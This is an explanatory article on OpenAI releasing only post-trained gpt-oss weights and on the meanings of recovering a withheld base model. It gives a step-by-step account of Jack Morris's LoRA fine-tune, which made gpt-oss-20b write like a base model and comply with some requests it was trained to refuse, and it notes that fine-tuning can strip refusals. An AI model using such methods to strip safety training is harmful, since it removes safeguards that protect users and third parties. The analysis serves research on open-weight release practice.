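# Releasing Only Post-Trained Model Weights While Withholding the Base Model

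## Base models, post-training and what "recovering the base" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers make one in two broad phases. In pretraining, they fit the program to an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A developer can publish either version, or both, for outsiders to run on their own machines. Some publish the assistant but withhold the base model, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with its two gpt-oss models. VentureBeat (2025) reported that within two weeks an outside researcher had trained the smaller one further until it wrote much like a base model again.

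Whether that undid the withholding depends on what "recovering the base" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how the two training phases work and what a published model consists of.

### From raw text to assistant

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, a model outputs p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole:

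p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model's text distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible continuation of a text. The software generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it and running the model again.

A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Most of the weights are arranged in rectangular arrays, or matrices. During pretraining, the developer's software runs the model on a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

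Many developers now add a stage called mid-training before post-training. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. It has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working one. It defines mid-training as any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than the first, typically longer than the second, and uses more specialised data, often including code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion for a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. The developers included instructions and written-out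 reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training.

Olmo 3 Base is the model produced by all these stages, as is usual for a released base model. A modern base model is therefore more than a model of the raw web, and may already lean a little towards answering and reasoning. Anyone who talks about recovering the base should say which point in the sequence they mean.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, but on different data. Next comes preference training, in which people or other models compare candidate responses to a request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer.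 Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first uses the comparisons to build a scoring system and then rewards the model for high scores. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace human judgement with a program that checks the result. The model attempts problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Such training plays a large part in producing reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

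Developers train a model to refuse by applying the same methods to dangerous or forbidden requests, with a refusal as the example response or as the preferred response in a pair. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "safety fine-tuning" for additional training meant to make a model safer.

An assistant still receives one unbroken sequence of tokens, as the documentation of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*. The chat template marks where the user stops and the assistant starts by wrapping each message in a fixed pattern of control tokens, with one to open the user's turn, one to close it and one to open the assistant's. Different assistants use different markers even when they descend from the same base model, and the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the assistant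 may carry on writing the user's message.

A base model isn't guaranteed to interpret these markers in any particular way. Ettinger and colleagues removed them from their mid-training data because a base model trained on data that included them inserted them throughout its output.

### One question, two kinds of continuation

Suppose a person types only "What is the capital of France?" An assistant, with its template in place, produces "The capital of France is Paris" and stops. A base model produces a plausible continuation of a document that might contain that line. One such document is a geography quiz, so the model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?" and a dozen more questions, or with a set of options marked A to D. *Beginner question*, a post by a newcomer on Hugging Face's forum, describes a similar result. The newcomer asked a small base model from Meta for the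 capital of Germany, and it produced a multiple-choice question with the options Columbus, Atlanta, New York and Denver, with Columbus marked as correct.

Other prompts produce other kinds of documents. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a base model from the French company Mistral responded to "List three causes of World War I" by writing a page from a homework-help site, with user names and timestamps.

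A base model may still be able to answer a question. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, points out that if the prompt reads "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", the base model may well continue with "Paris", because such text usually continues that way. He distinguishes capability, which comes largely from pretraining, from response policy, which post-training supplies. Base-like behaviour, then, means continuing arbitrary text as a document would continue, without answering as an assistant, reasoning aloud or refusing. A base model can still write a refusal when the document seems to call for one, as in a scene where a clerk turns a customer away.

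### What a developer releases, and what others can do with it

A checkpoint is a copy of all of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers usually save one after each stage, and some publish the whole series. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints for a 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier OLMo 2 family: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage. The last three are post-trained checkpoints.

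An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard, requiring the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to compute the full probability distribution for any input. An open-weight model need not be open source in the strict sense, since its training data and training pipeline can stay private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release.

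An open-weight release covers a particular checkpoint. Training overwrites the weights in place, so that checkpoint contains no copy of earlier checkpoints. Unless the developer publishes those too, outsiders have only the last one.

They can, however, train the model further. Fine-tuning is any training that starts from an existing checkpoint, and most post-training is fine-tuning in this sense. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the existing matrix W alone and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

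W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change each one independently. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, which makes 131,072 numbers to train, or one for every 128 in the original matrix. The correction BA is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can change every entry of W, but not independently, because each row of BA must be a linear combination of the 16 rows of A.

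After training, the user can add BA to W and save the sum as a single matrix, W′. Anyone who also has BA can subtract it to recover W, but W can't be recovered from W′ alone because each possible BA implies a different W. An outsider who applies LoRA to a published assistant adds a new correction to the post-trained weights and trains it until the output looks right. This procedure doesn't require the new correction to cancel the changes that post-training made.

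### Three meanings of getting the base back

The strongest claim about an outsider's substitute for a withheld base model is that the two have identical weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) defines a version that allows for error, in which recovery succeeds to precision ε if the distances between each recovered matrix and its original add up to less than ε.

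Recovering the base can instead mean matching its text distribution, so that after any context the substitute gives every next token the same probability as the base model does. A natural measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single context, it is the sum over all possible next tokens of p_base · log(p_base / p_substitute), and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Averaging it over many contexts gives one error figure for the substitute.

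Recovering the base can also mean reproducing only its kind of behaviour. The substitute should continue documents and should not adopt an assistant's manner, reason aloud or refuse. This standard is closer to a checklist than to a measure of distance from the original model, and people judge it by reading samples.

Two models with the same weights, architecture and tokenizer compute the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences, so they have the same distribution. Any models with the same distribution have the same behaviour, because a model's behaviour consists of samples from its distribution.

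Neither implication holds in reverse. Two base models can behave alike without having the same distribution. If two companies each pretrain a base model on their own collection of text, both models may turn the question about France into a quiz. They will still give different probabilities to the next question, and one may be able to recite a book that was not in the other's training data. If behaviour were all that mattered, any developer's base model could replace the withheld one.

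That equal distributions do not require equal weights is less obvious, but a network with two hidden neurons shows it. Each neuron multiplies the input x by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result by zero and multiplies what is left by its outgoing weight. The network adds the two results. Here are three settings of the four weights:

| Setting | First neuron (in, out) | Second neuron (in, out) | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −2 |
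|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | −1, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 5 | 2, 3 | 6 | 10 |
| First neuron rescaled | 4, 1.5 | −1, 5 | 6 | 10 |

The outputs also agree at every other x. Swapping the neurons changes only the order of a sum, and halving a neuron's outgoing weight cancels the effect of doubling its incoming one. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), which for 4,096 neurons is a number with more than 13,000 digits. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe similar weight changes that preserve the outputs of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

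An outsider who starts from a published checkpoint will not usually find the neurons shuffled, so reordering is a minor obstacle. A bigger obstacle is that large networks have many weight settings that give the same or nearly the same output. Someone who fine-tunes until the text looks right will stop at one of these settings, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the one the developer started from.

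The implications are also less clear-cut when there are errors. A small error in the weights can change the distribution a little or a lot, because some weights matter far more than others. And the average error in the distribution can be small even when the error on rare text is large. If a passage accounts for one token in 100,000 and the substitute is off by 10 units of divergence on each of the passage's tokens, the average rises by only 0.0001.

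A statement such as "the base model is cheap to recover" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Someone who wants free-running prose needs the behaviour. Someone who wants to find out how probable the base model made a certain sentence, or whether it had memorised a certain book, needs the distribution to be accurate for that text. A researcher who wants to subtract the base model from the assistant, to see what post-training changed inside the network, needs the weights. Anyone can check the behaviour by reading samples, but measuring the error in the distribution or the weights requires the original base model, which the developer has withheld. Jack Morris, who made the gpt-oss derivative, told critics that he had not recovered the weights. He claimed only to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", as VentureBeat quoted him, and that error cannot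 be measured directly without the base model that OpenAI withheld.

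## What gpt-oss and other open-weight releases left out

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and published only post-trained checkpoints. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 was a base model because OpenAI had not yet begun turning its language models into assistants.

### The gpt-oss release

Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents them as reasoning models that outsiders can run on their own hardware and customise.

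Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. Most of the weights in each layer belong to small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only four of them for each token. The larger model has 128 experts per layer and 116.8 billion weights, and it uses about 5.1 billion of those weights per token. The smaller has 32 experts per layer and 20.9 billion weights, and it uses 3.6 billion per token.

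OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) outlines how the models were trained. OpenAI pretrained them on trillions of tokens of text, focusing on science, programming and general knowledge, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the smaller took a little over a tenth of that. OpenAI then post-trained both with roughly the same recipe as o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models. This meant supervised fine-tuning, then a large amount of reinforcement learning, which taught the models to reason in writing before answering and to use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI also trained them to refuse unsafe requests.

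During post-training, OpenAI rounded the expert weights to a compact format that takes 4.25 bits per weight. This shrinks the larger model to 60.8 GiB, small enough to fit on a single 80 GB chip. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for pretraining, the same model would take about 218 GiB. OpenAI hasn't said what precision it used for pretraining, but the published files probably differ from the pretrained checkpoint in number format as well as in what the model learned during post-training.

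Unlike base models, the gpt-oss models also depend on their own chat template, which OpenAI named harmony. When instructions conflict, the system message takes priority over the developer's, which takes priority over the user's. Harmony also sorts the model's output into separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the answer the user sees. OpenAI warns on the download page for the larger model, *gpt-oss-120b*, that both models should be used only with harmony and "will not work correctly otherwise".

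That page offers gpt-oss in two sizes, which it calls "flavors", and neither is a pretrained checkpoint. This is easy to miss because people also use "base model" loosely for any model that others can build on. OpenAI's own developer page, *gpt-oss*, describes open-weight models as "freely available base models". The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* has separate entries for the weights of the base model and of the model that users interact with, but both link to the same post-trained files. The index's rules allow one entry to mirror the other where the distinction doesn't apply, but it does apply to gpt-oss, because OpenAI describes pretraining and post-training as separate phases. A reader of the index could easily conclude that the base model is available.

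No public explanation has come to light for why OpenAI withheld the gpt-oss base model. The announcement doesn't mention a pretrained checkpoint. The help page, which OpenAI was still maintaining in June 2026, doesn't mention one either, although it answers questions about cost, fine-tuning and whether the models count as open source. By then OpenAI had also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content against a written policy.

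### What other developers published

Nathan Lambert, who helps develop the Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *gpt-oss* on the day of the release that anyone following the field would have expected the omission. Practice was mixed at the time and has remained so.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published both the base and post-trained versions of its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 only weeks earlier. Its download collection, *Kimi-K2* (2025), lists Kimi-K2-Base beside the post-trained versions. Moonshot's description of the model, preserved in Unsloth's *Kimi K2*, recommends the base to researchers and builders who want "full control" over fine-tuning, and the post-trained model to people who want a model ready for chat.

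A footnote in the same description shows how withholding a base model can limit other developers. Moonshot wanted to compare its base model with those of its competitors, but Alibaba had not published a base checkpoint for its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so Moonshot had to use a smaller base model from the previous Qwen generation.

Moonshot AI later stopped publishing a base model for each new release. By May 2026 it was offering Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 without base versions. Two days before the release of Kimi K3, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) announced a single planned download. The weights came out on 27 July 2026 with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A copy of the accompanying documentation on Hugging Face doesn't mention a base model.

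DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published base and post-trained versions of both sizes of its V4 model, all under the permissive MIT licence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a much fuller release of a different model family from Kimi K2. That release included 380 checkpoints of six models, covering every stage of training, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code.

| Developer | Model | Date | Base model released? |
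|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | For some sizes; not for the 235B model as of Moonshot's comparison |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | No |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Yes, with checkpoints from other stages |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | None listed as of May 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | 2026 | For some sizes; full list unconfirmed |
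| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro | April 2026 | Yes, for both |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | By May 2026 | None listed as of May 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None announced; later release unconfirmed |
| K2-Horizon team | Six models | November 2026 | Yes, with checkpoints from every stage |

It is unconfirmed whether Gemma 4, Inkling, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo came with base models. The other releases in the table show that neither size nor nationality alone determines whether a developer publishes one. DeepSeek published a base model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Some Chinese developers published base models and others didn't, and the American Allen Institute published everything.

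### Why a developer might hold the base back

Safety is probably the most obvious reason to withhold a base model. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so publishing one gives everybody a model without that safeguard. Lambert comes close to this argument when he suggests that OpenAI could win over researchers by accepting "more risk" and releasing models that are easier to modify, such as the base models. He doesn't say what the risk is, and he is speaking for himself.

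OpenAI's published case for releasing gpt-oss makes this explanation less convincing. In the model card, the company accepts that determined attackers could fine-tune the weights to get past the refusals. It therefore made non-refusing versions of gpt-oss-120b, tested what they could do in biology and cybersecurity, and used the results in deciding to release. If that decision already allowed for the loss of refusals, a lack of refusals is a weak reason to withhold the base model. The base model could still differ in safety in some other way, such as being a better starting point for harmful training than the assistant. The tests OpenAI describes don't settle that, because they started from the assistant.

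A second possible reason is that a base model reveals more about its training data. Given the opening of a book, a base model may continue it word for word, while an assistant is more likely to discuss the book or decline. Lambert calls base models "potentially even more revealing" and separately points out that American companies face many open lawsuits, including over copyright, and can't take back a model after releasing it. He doesn't say that OpenAI withheld the base model for this reason.

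VentureBeat reported that Jack Morris's base-like version of gpt-oss-20b reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. His brief fine-tuning on web pages is unlikely to have taught the model those passages, so they were almost certainly in the weights OpenAI published, even though it withheld the base model. Six excerpts are too few to show how much copyrighted text the model holds, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the real base would have reproduced more. A developer worried about lawsuits might still see some value in withholding the base model, because it makes extraction take work even if it can't prevent it.

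A company can publish a base model and still keep its training data private, as DeepSeek has done. DeepSeek describes V4's training data only as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality" tokens. But it may be less worried about American copyright suits, so its choice is weak evidence of what a company in OpenAI's position would risk.

Competition could also be a reason to withhold a base model. A rival that starts from one saves the cost of pretraining and can add whatever post-training it likes. Moonshot's work on its own models suggests how useful that starting point is. According to Microsoft's *Moonshot AI*, Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi-K2-Base on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2's original pretraining used about the same number, 15.5 trillion. Because K2-Base is public, another company with enough computing power could have attempted the same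 thing.

No developer has given this as its reason, and the commentary on gpt-oss mostly concerns a different kind of copying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), warned that the release would help Chinese companies through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. He also expected them to work out OpenAI's training methods. He was mostly concerned about the written reasoning that gpt-oss produces, which a base model would not have supplied. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* similarly suggested that a rival might reverse-engineer OpenAI's technology from training data and code, but OpenAI didn't publish these and a base checkpoint doesn't contain them. Withholding the base model therefore does little to prevent either distillation or this kind of reverse-engineering.

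Withholding the base model might do more to hinder a rival that wants to skip pretraining, but the saving is modest for models this small. Mowshowitz puts the computing cost of the larger gpt-oss model at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, and that of the smaller at a tenth as much. As he says, most of the real cost lies in gathering the data and working out how to train. A base model would give a rival the benefit of that work too, but so do the post-trained weights, which the Apache licence allows a rival to build on.

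The last possible reason is that a base model would have been a second product, with different instructions and a different audience from gpt-oss, which OpenAI built to work in one format. Someone who loaded the base model by mistake and asked a question might get a page of quiz questions and conclude that the model was broken. Even with the assistants, Mowshowitz mentions reports that many people had configured them wrongly, which may have made them look worse than they were. Lambert thought OpenAI was aiming the release more at businesses than at researchers, which fits this explanation, though he doesn't offer it as one.

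Download figures suggest that few people would have noticed a missing base model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro base had 11,400 downloads, compared with 2.97 million for the post-trained model, and its V4-Flash base had 11,900, compared with 1.72 million. Moonshot's K2-Base had 9,900, compared with 823,000 for one of the post-trained versions. These counts are a poor measure of importance, since a single download of a base model can lead to a line of research or a new family of assistants. But a company that mainly wants wide use would see little demand for one.

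However, a base model takes little effort to publish once it exists. DeepSeek's V4 also has an unusual message format, for which the company supplies conversion scripts, yet DeepSeek released the base models as separate downloads. Low demand and a special format could explain why a developer didn't bother to publish a base model, but they give it little reason to object to publishing one.

### When it is unclear which checkpoint is the base

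Even when a developer publishes a checkpoint labelled "base", the label can be disputed. Alibaba's Qwen team used chat control tokens in training its Qwen3.5 "Base" checkpoints, and users asked whether those checkpoints were clean.

Training a base model on the control tokens in advance saves work for people who later build an assistant from it. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never appears in the training text, its row holds nothing useful, so anyone building an assistant with the standard template has to train the rows for the control tokens. LoRA, as usually applied, does not train the embedding table, so they may have to train that table as well, and it is large. In gpt-oss-20b, the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each, so the input and output tables together hold about 1.16 billion weights, more than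 5% of the model.

Whether the result is clean depends on what a user needs it for. Somebody building an assistant loses nothing and saves some effort, but somebody measuring how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from post-training may have a problem, because the supposed starting point may already have some of that behaviour. How serious this is depends on what surrounded the control tokens in training, which the phrase "trained on control tokens" doesn't specify. If they came wrapped around complete conversations, the model will have learned that an answer follows a question, but if they appeared in text without conversations, it would have learned much less about how to be an assistant.

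Users can partly test this by giving the model ordinary documents without any control tokens and counting how often it inserts one or starts answering. They can also wrap a question in the chat template and see whether the model answers it and stops. A model that does so has learned the format, but only the developer's records could show whether it learned from a modest amount of conversation in the pretraining data or from a full round of supervised fine-tuning.

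The Olmo 3 developers removed the control tokens, but instructions and written-out reasoning remain in the mid-training data, so the base model still learns from assistant-like text. By a strict standard, Olmo 3 Base isn't clean, and perhaps few recent base models are. But the Allen Institute published its data and earlier checkpoints, so a researcher who objects to the mid-training can inspect what went into it or use a checkpoint from before it began. *K2-Horizon* allows the same choice, with 68 checkpoints for its largest model alone. When a developer publishes only one base checkpoint, researchers have to accept its decision about which stage of training counts as the base model.

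Kimi K2.5 was built from K2-Base, which is public, by pretraining it on another 15 trillion tokens and then post-training it. Moonshot lists no checkpoint from between those two stages, so outsiders lack the base model they would need to measure what post-training changed. If they subtracted K2-Base's weights from K2.5's, most of the difference would come from the additional pretraining, including everything the model learned about images.

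For gpt-oss, too, it is unclear which checkpoint OpenAI would have had to release. The obvious candidate is the last one before supervised fine-tuning. The model card describes pretraining followed by post-training and mentions no separate mid-training, but OpenAI may have changed the data mix late in pretraining, as many developers do. If so, a researcher interested in what the model absorbed from the web might prefer a checkpoint from before the change, which would be closer to a model of general text. A company building its own assistant would usually want the later checkpoint because it would be better at science and programming.

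The dispute over Qwen3.5 could also have arisen over gpt-oss if OpenAI had published the pretrained checkpoint. OpenAI used a single tokenizer, which includes harmony's control tokens, in every stage of training, so the checkpoint had an embedding for each of them. The embeddings don't show that any pretraining text contained these tokens, but users would have had good reason to ask, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

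Distillation makes the question harder. VentureBeat reported that critics thought OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Some users went further and guessed that OpenAI had trained it on the output of its other models from the start, so there had never been an ordinary base model. The model card's account of pretraining on trillions of tokens is evidence that there was a pretraining phase, but it doesn't reveal how many of those tokens came from other models. OpenAI's statement that it used techniques "informed by" o3 and other internal systems could refer to synthetic data or only to experience gained in building those systems.

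If much of gpt-oss's pretraining text was synthetic, the checkpoint from before post-training would still be the base model, but it might not behave as people expect one to. Given the start of an angry forum post, it might continue in the even tone of a textbook, because so much of its training text was written that way. An outsider who fine-tuned gpt-oss on ordinary web pages could then end up with a model that sounded more like the web than OpenAI's base model did. The result would look like a successful recovery to anyone reading samples, even though the fine-tuning had moved the model's text distribution further from that of the base model OpenAI withheld.

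## Making gpt-oss-20b write like a base model again

Jack Morris, then a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to write like a base model. He published the result in August 2025 as gpt-oss-20b-base, under a licence that allows commercial use.

VentureBeat reported that he had first tried, without success, to get base-like text from the released model with prompts alone. A conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, led him to treat undoing post-training as a small optimisation problem. Post-training might have left most of the pretrained knowledge in the weights and mainly changed how the model responds to a prompt. If so, a small low-rank update might be enough, since it would only have to stop the model from treating every piece of text as a request and wouldn't have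 to add any knowledge.

### The fine-tuning run

Morris, writing as jxm, describes in *gpt-oss-20b-base* a rank-16 LoRA correction to the MLP blocks of layers 7, 15 and 23. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and in gpt-oss it consists of the experts. The software numbers the model's 24 layers from zero, so these are the eighth, sixteenth and last. He reports 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model. After training, he added the correction to the original weights, so the download works like any other model.

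Morris trained the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, on documents from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. He left out the chat template and kept the format as close to pretraining as he could, so that the model would start writing freely again without learning anything new. Training ran for 1,500 steps with 16 documents per step, each cut off at 8,192 tokens. The learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, was 0.000002, while LoRA runs often use a rate fifty or more times higher.

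The parameter count doesn't fit the rest of this description. The dimensions that OpenAI gives for gpt-oss-20b imply that each expert has three matrices of 2,880 by 2,880. Common software stores two of them as a single matrix, so a rank-16 correction to every expert in three layers has 22,118,400 trainable numbers. A rank-32 correction that also covers the matrices for attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) in all 24 layers has exactly 60,162,048, which matches his count. Perhaps Morris copied the count from another run, or perhaps the correction was larger and reached more of the model than he described. Subtracting the weights of gpt-oss-20b from those of Morris's model would show which matrices differ. The correction is under 1% of the model in either case, but the claim that changing three layers was enough depends on the answer.

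### What the run cost

Morris told VentureBeat that training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours. OpenAI used a little over 210,000 chip-hours on H100s to train gpt-oss-20b, roughly 270 times as many. The two chips have about the same processing power and differ mainly in memory, which is larger and faster on the H200. At the $2 to $4 an hour implied by Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate for the larger model, 768 hours would cost between $1,500 and $3,100, though the H200 may well rent for more.

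The gap in data is wider. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 16 documents, each capped at 8,192 tokens, so it used at most 196,608,000 tokens, and probably far fewer because most web pages are shorter than the cap. That maximum is about 0.02% of one trillion tokens, and OpenAI used trillions in pretraining.

VentureBeat reports about 20,000 documents, but 1,500 steps of 16 documents each would take 24,000. The lower figure may just be approximate. Morris also said that the training framework crashed often and that he wrote his own program to save progress frequently and skip batches that might overload the chips' memory. If he counted skipped batches as steps, 250 of them would explain the difference.

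Those crashes suggest that the job requires less than four days. Morris used about 0.4% of OpenAI's chip time to process at most 0.02% of its tokens, so his chips processed text at least eighteen times more slowly than OpenAI's. At OpenAI's pace, 197 million tokens would have taken about 40 chip-hours. Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model with public tools was awkward in August 2025, and somebody repeating the run with better software should need much less chip time. But recovery also takes skill, and the scarce skills here were probably knowing what to try and getting the tools to run at all.

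### What the model writes

Given the question "What is the capital of France?", gpt-oss-20b-base writes more quiz questions instead of answering, about the president of Peru, the number of ounces in a pound and the largest desert in the world. Given "Hello!", it writes a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry, including a Facebook friend request. Given "google.com/", it writes a string of advertising codes like those in long web addresses.

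These are among the samples Morris published, and they resemble web text, including the low-quality kind. Some are poor even by that standard. A passage about the computer game *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?* describes the thief players chase as their travelling partner, and later calls her "Caban". Real base models of this size also make such mistakes, so they are weak evidence of whether gpt-oss-20b is writing like a base model again.

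The model no longer reasons in writing before it continues a text, and it complies with some requests that OpenAI trained the original to refuse. Morris largely succeeded by the behavioural standard of recovery, though the evidence is a handful of samples and his own account. His description of the model does not include its loss on held-out text, its benchmark scores or how often it reverts to acting like an assistant.

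Morris noted that the modified model can still respond like a polite chatbot when a prompt is laid out as an exchange between a human and an assistant. With OpenAI's chat template, it still carries out reasoning tasks, though less well than before. Some critics concluded that the fine-tuning had only stopped the model from treating every text as a conversation. On this view, the assistant character that OpenAI trained into the model remains and appears whenever a prompt resembles a chat.

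The critics are probably right about the chat template. The base model may have been trained on little or no text in that format, so most of the ability to reason in it must come from post-training. The human-and-assistant prompt is weaker evidence. OpenAI's training data runs to June 2024, by which time people had been posting ChatGPT conversations online for a year and a half. The withheld base model was very likely trained on many of them, and it too might continue such a prompt as a polite chatbot. To distinguish leftover post-training from imitation, one would have to know how often the withheld model does this, and how. If Morris's model used phrases or ways of refusing peculiar to gpt-oss much more often than the withheld model, that would point to leftover post-training.

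### How close it is to the base model's distribution

Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", though not its weights. This leaves open how large the error is, which matters because every language model, including the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, matches that distribution with some error.

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, so the case that it is small rests on an argument. The update was too small to teach the model much, yet the model now writes fluently on many subjects, so its fluency and knowledge must come from OpenAI's pretraining. That much is convincing, because 197 million tokens at such a low learning rate can't teach a model English, quiz questions and the theory of relativity. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) also supports this, describing how knowledge that a model seems to lose in fine-tuning often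 remains stored and recoverable.

The argument shows that much of the pretrained content survived, but not that all of it did, or that the model now gives this content the same probabilities as the base model did. Post-training may have permanently overwritten some knowledge, and a 2024 experiment on models whose base weights are public shows how easily an outsider could miss such a loss.

In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base versions of Meta's Llama 2 on instructions and responses, in ten passes through the data. They then "restored" the models by training them on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that closely matches Llama 2's pretraining data. They chose about 40,000 passages that Llama already found easy to predict, so that the training would bring back the base model's behavior without adding knowledge. Morris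 used the same idea a year later, but Zhang and colleagues could compare their result with the real base model.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose steadily on web text during the instruction tuning. Restoration always brought it back to the base model's level, however far it had risen. After short instruction tuning, restored models also scored about as well as the base model or better on MMLU and ARC, two tests of knowledge, but after long tuning they stayed clearly below it. Someone testing only on web text would have missed this gap.

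It is hard to say which group gpt-oss-20b resembles. OpenAI's post-training was far more extensive than ten passes over a small set of instructions, which suggests more damage. But part of the damage in the experiment came from memorising the same few examples, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of problems may not cause such memorisation. The result does show that a model can write normal web text again and still have lost knowledge.

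### The pull of FineWeb

Even if all the knowledge survived, training on FineWeb doesn't aim at OpenAI's base model. The average loss of a model with distribution p, on text drawn from a distribution q, is

L(p) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

Here H(q) measures how unpredictable the text is, which no model can change, and D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text and the model. Training can lower only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. When the training text is FineWeb, q is the distribution of FineWeb text, and the base model's distribution does not appear in the formula.

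OpenAI emphasizes science and programming, so its base model presumably assigns more probability to code and technical writing than their share of FineWeb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that documents come in only three kinds, and that FineWeb is 98% web prose, 1.5% code and 0.5% assistant replies. The models can then be compared by the probability each assigns to these kinds at the start of a new document.

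| Model | Web prose | Code | Assistant reply | Loss on FineWeb | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld base | 68% | 30% | 2% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Released assistant | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.98 | 2.24 |
| After a little fine-tuning | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| After a lot of fine-tuning | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The loss on FineWeb falls throughout training and ends lower than the base model's. The divergence from the base model falls at first, then rises as the model stops predicting code. The person running the training sees only the loss, so they can't tell when to stop.

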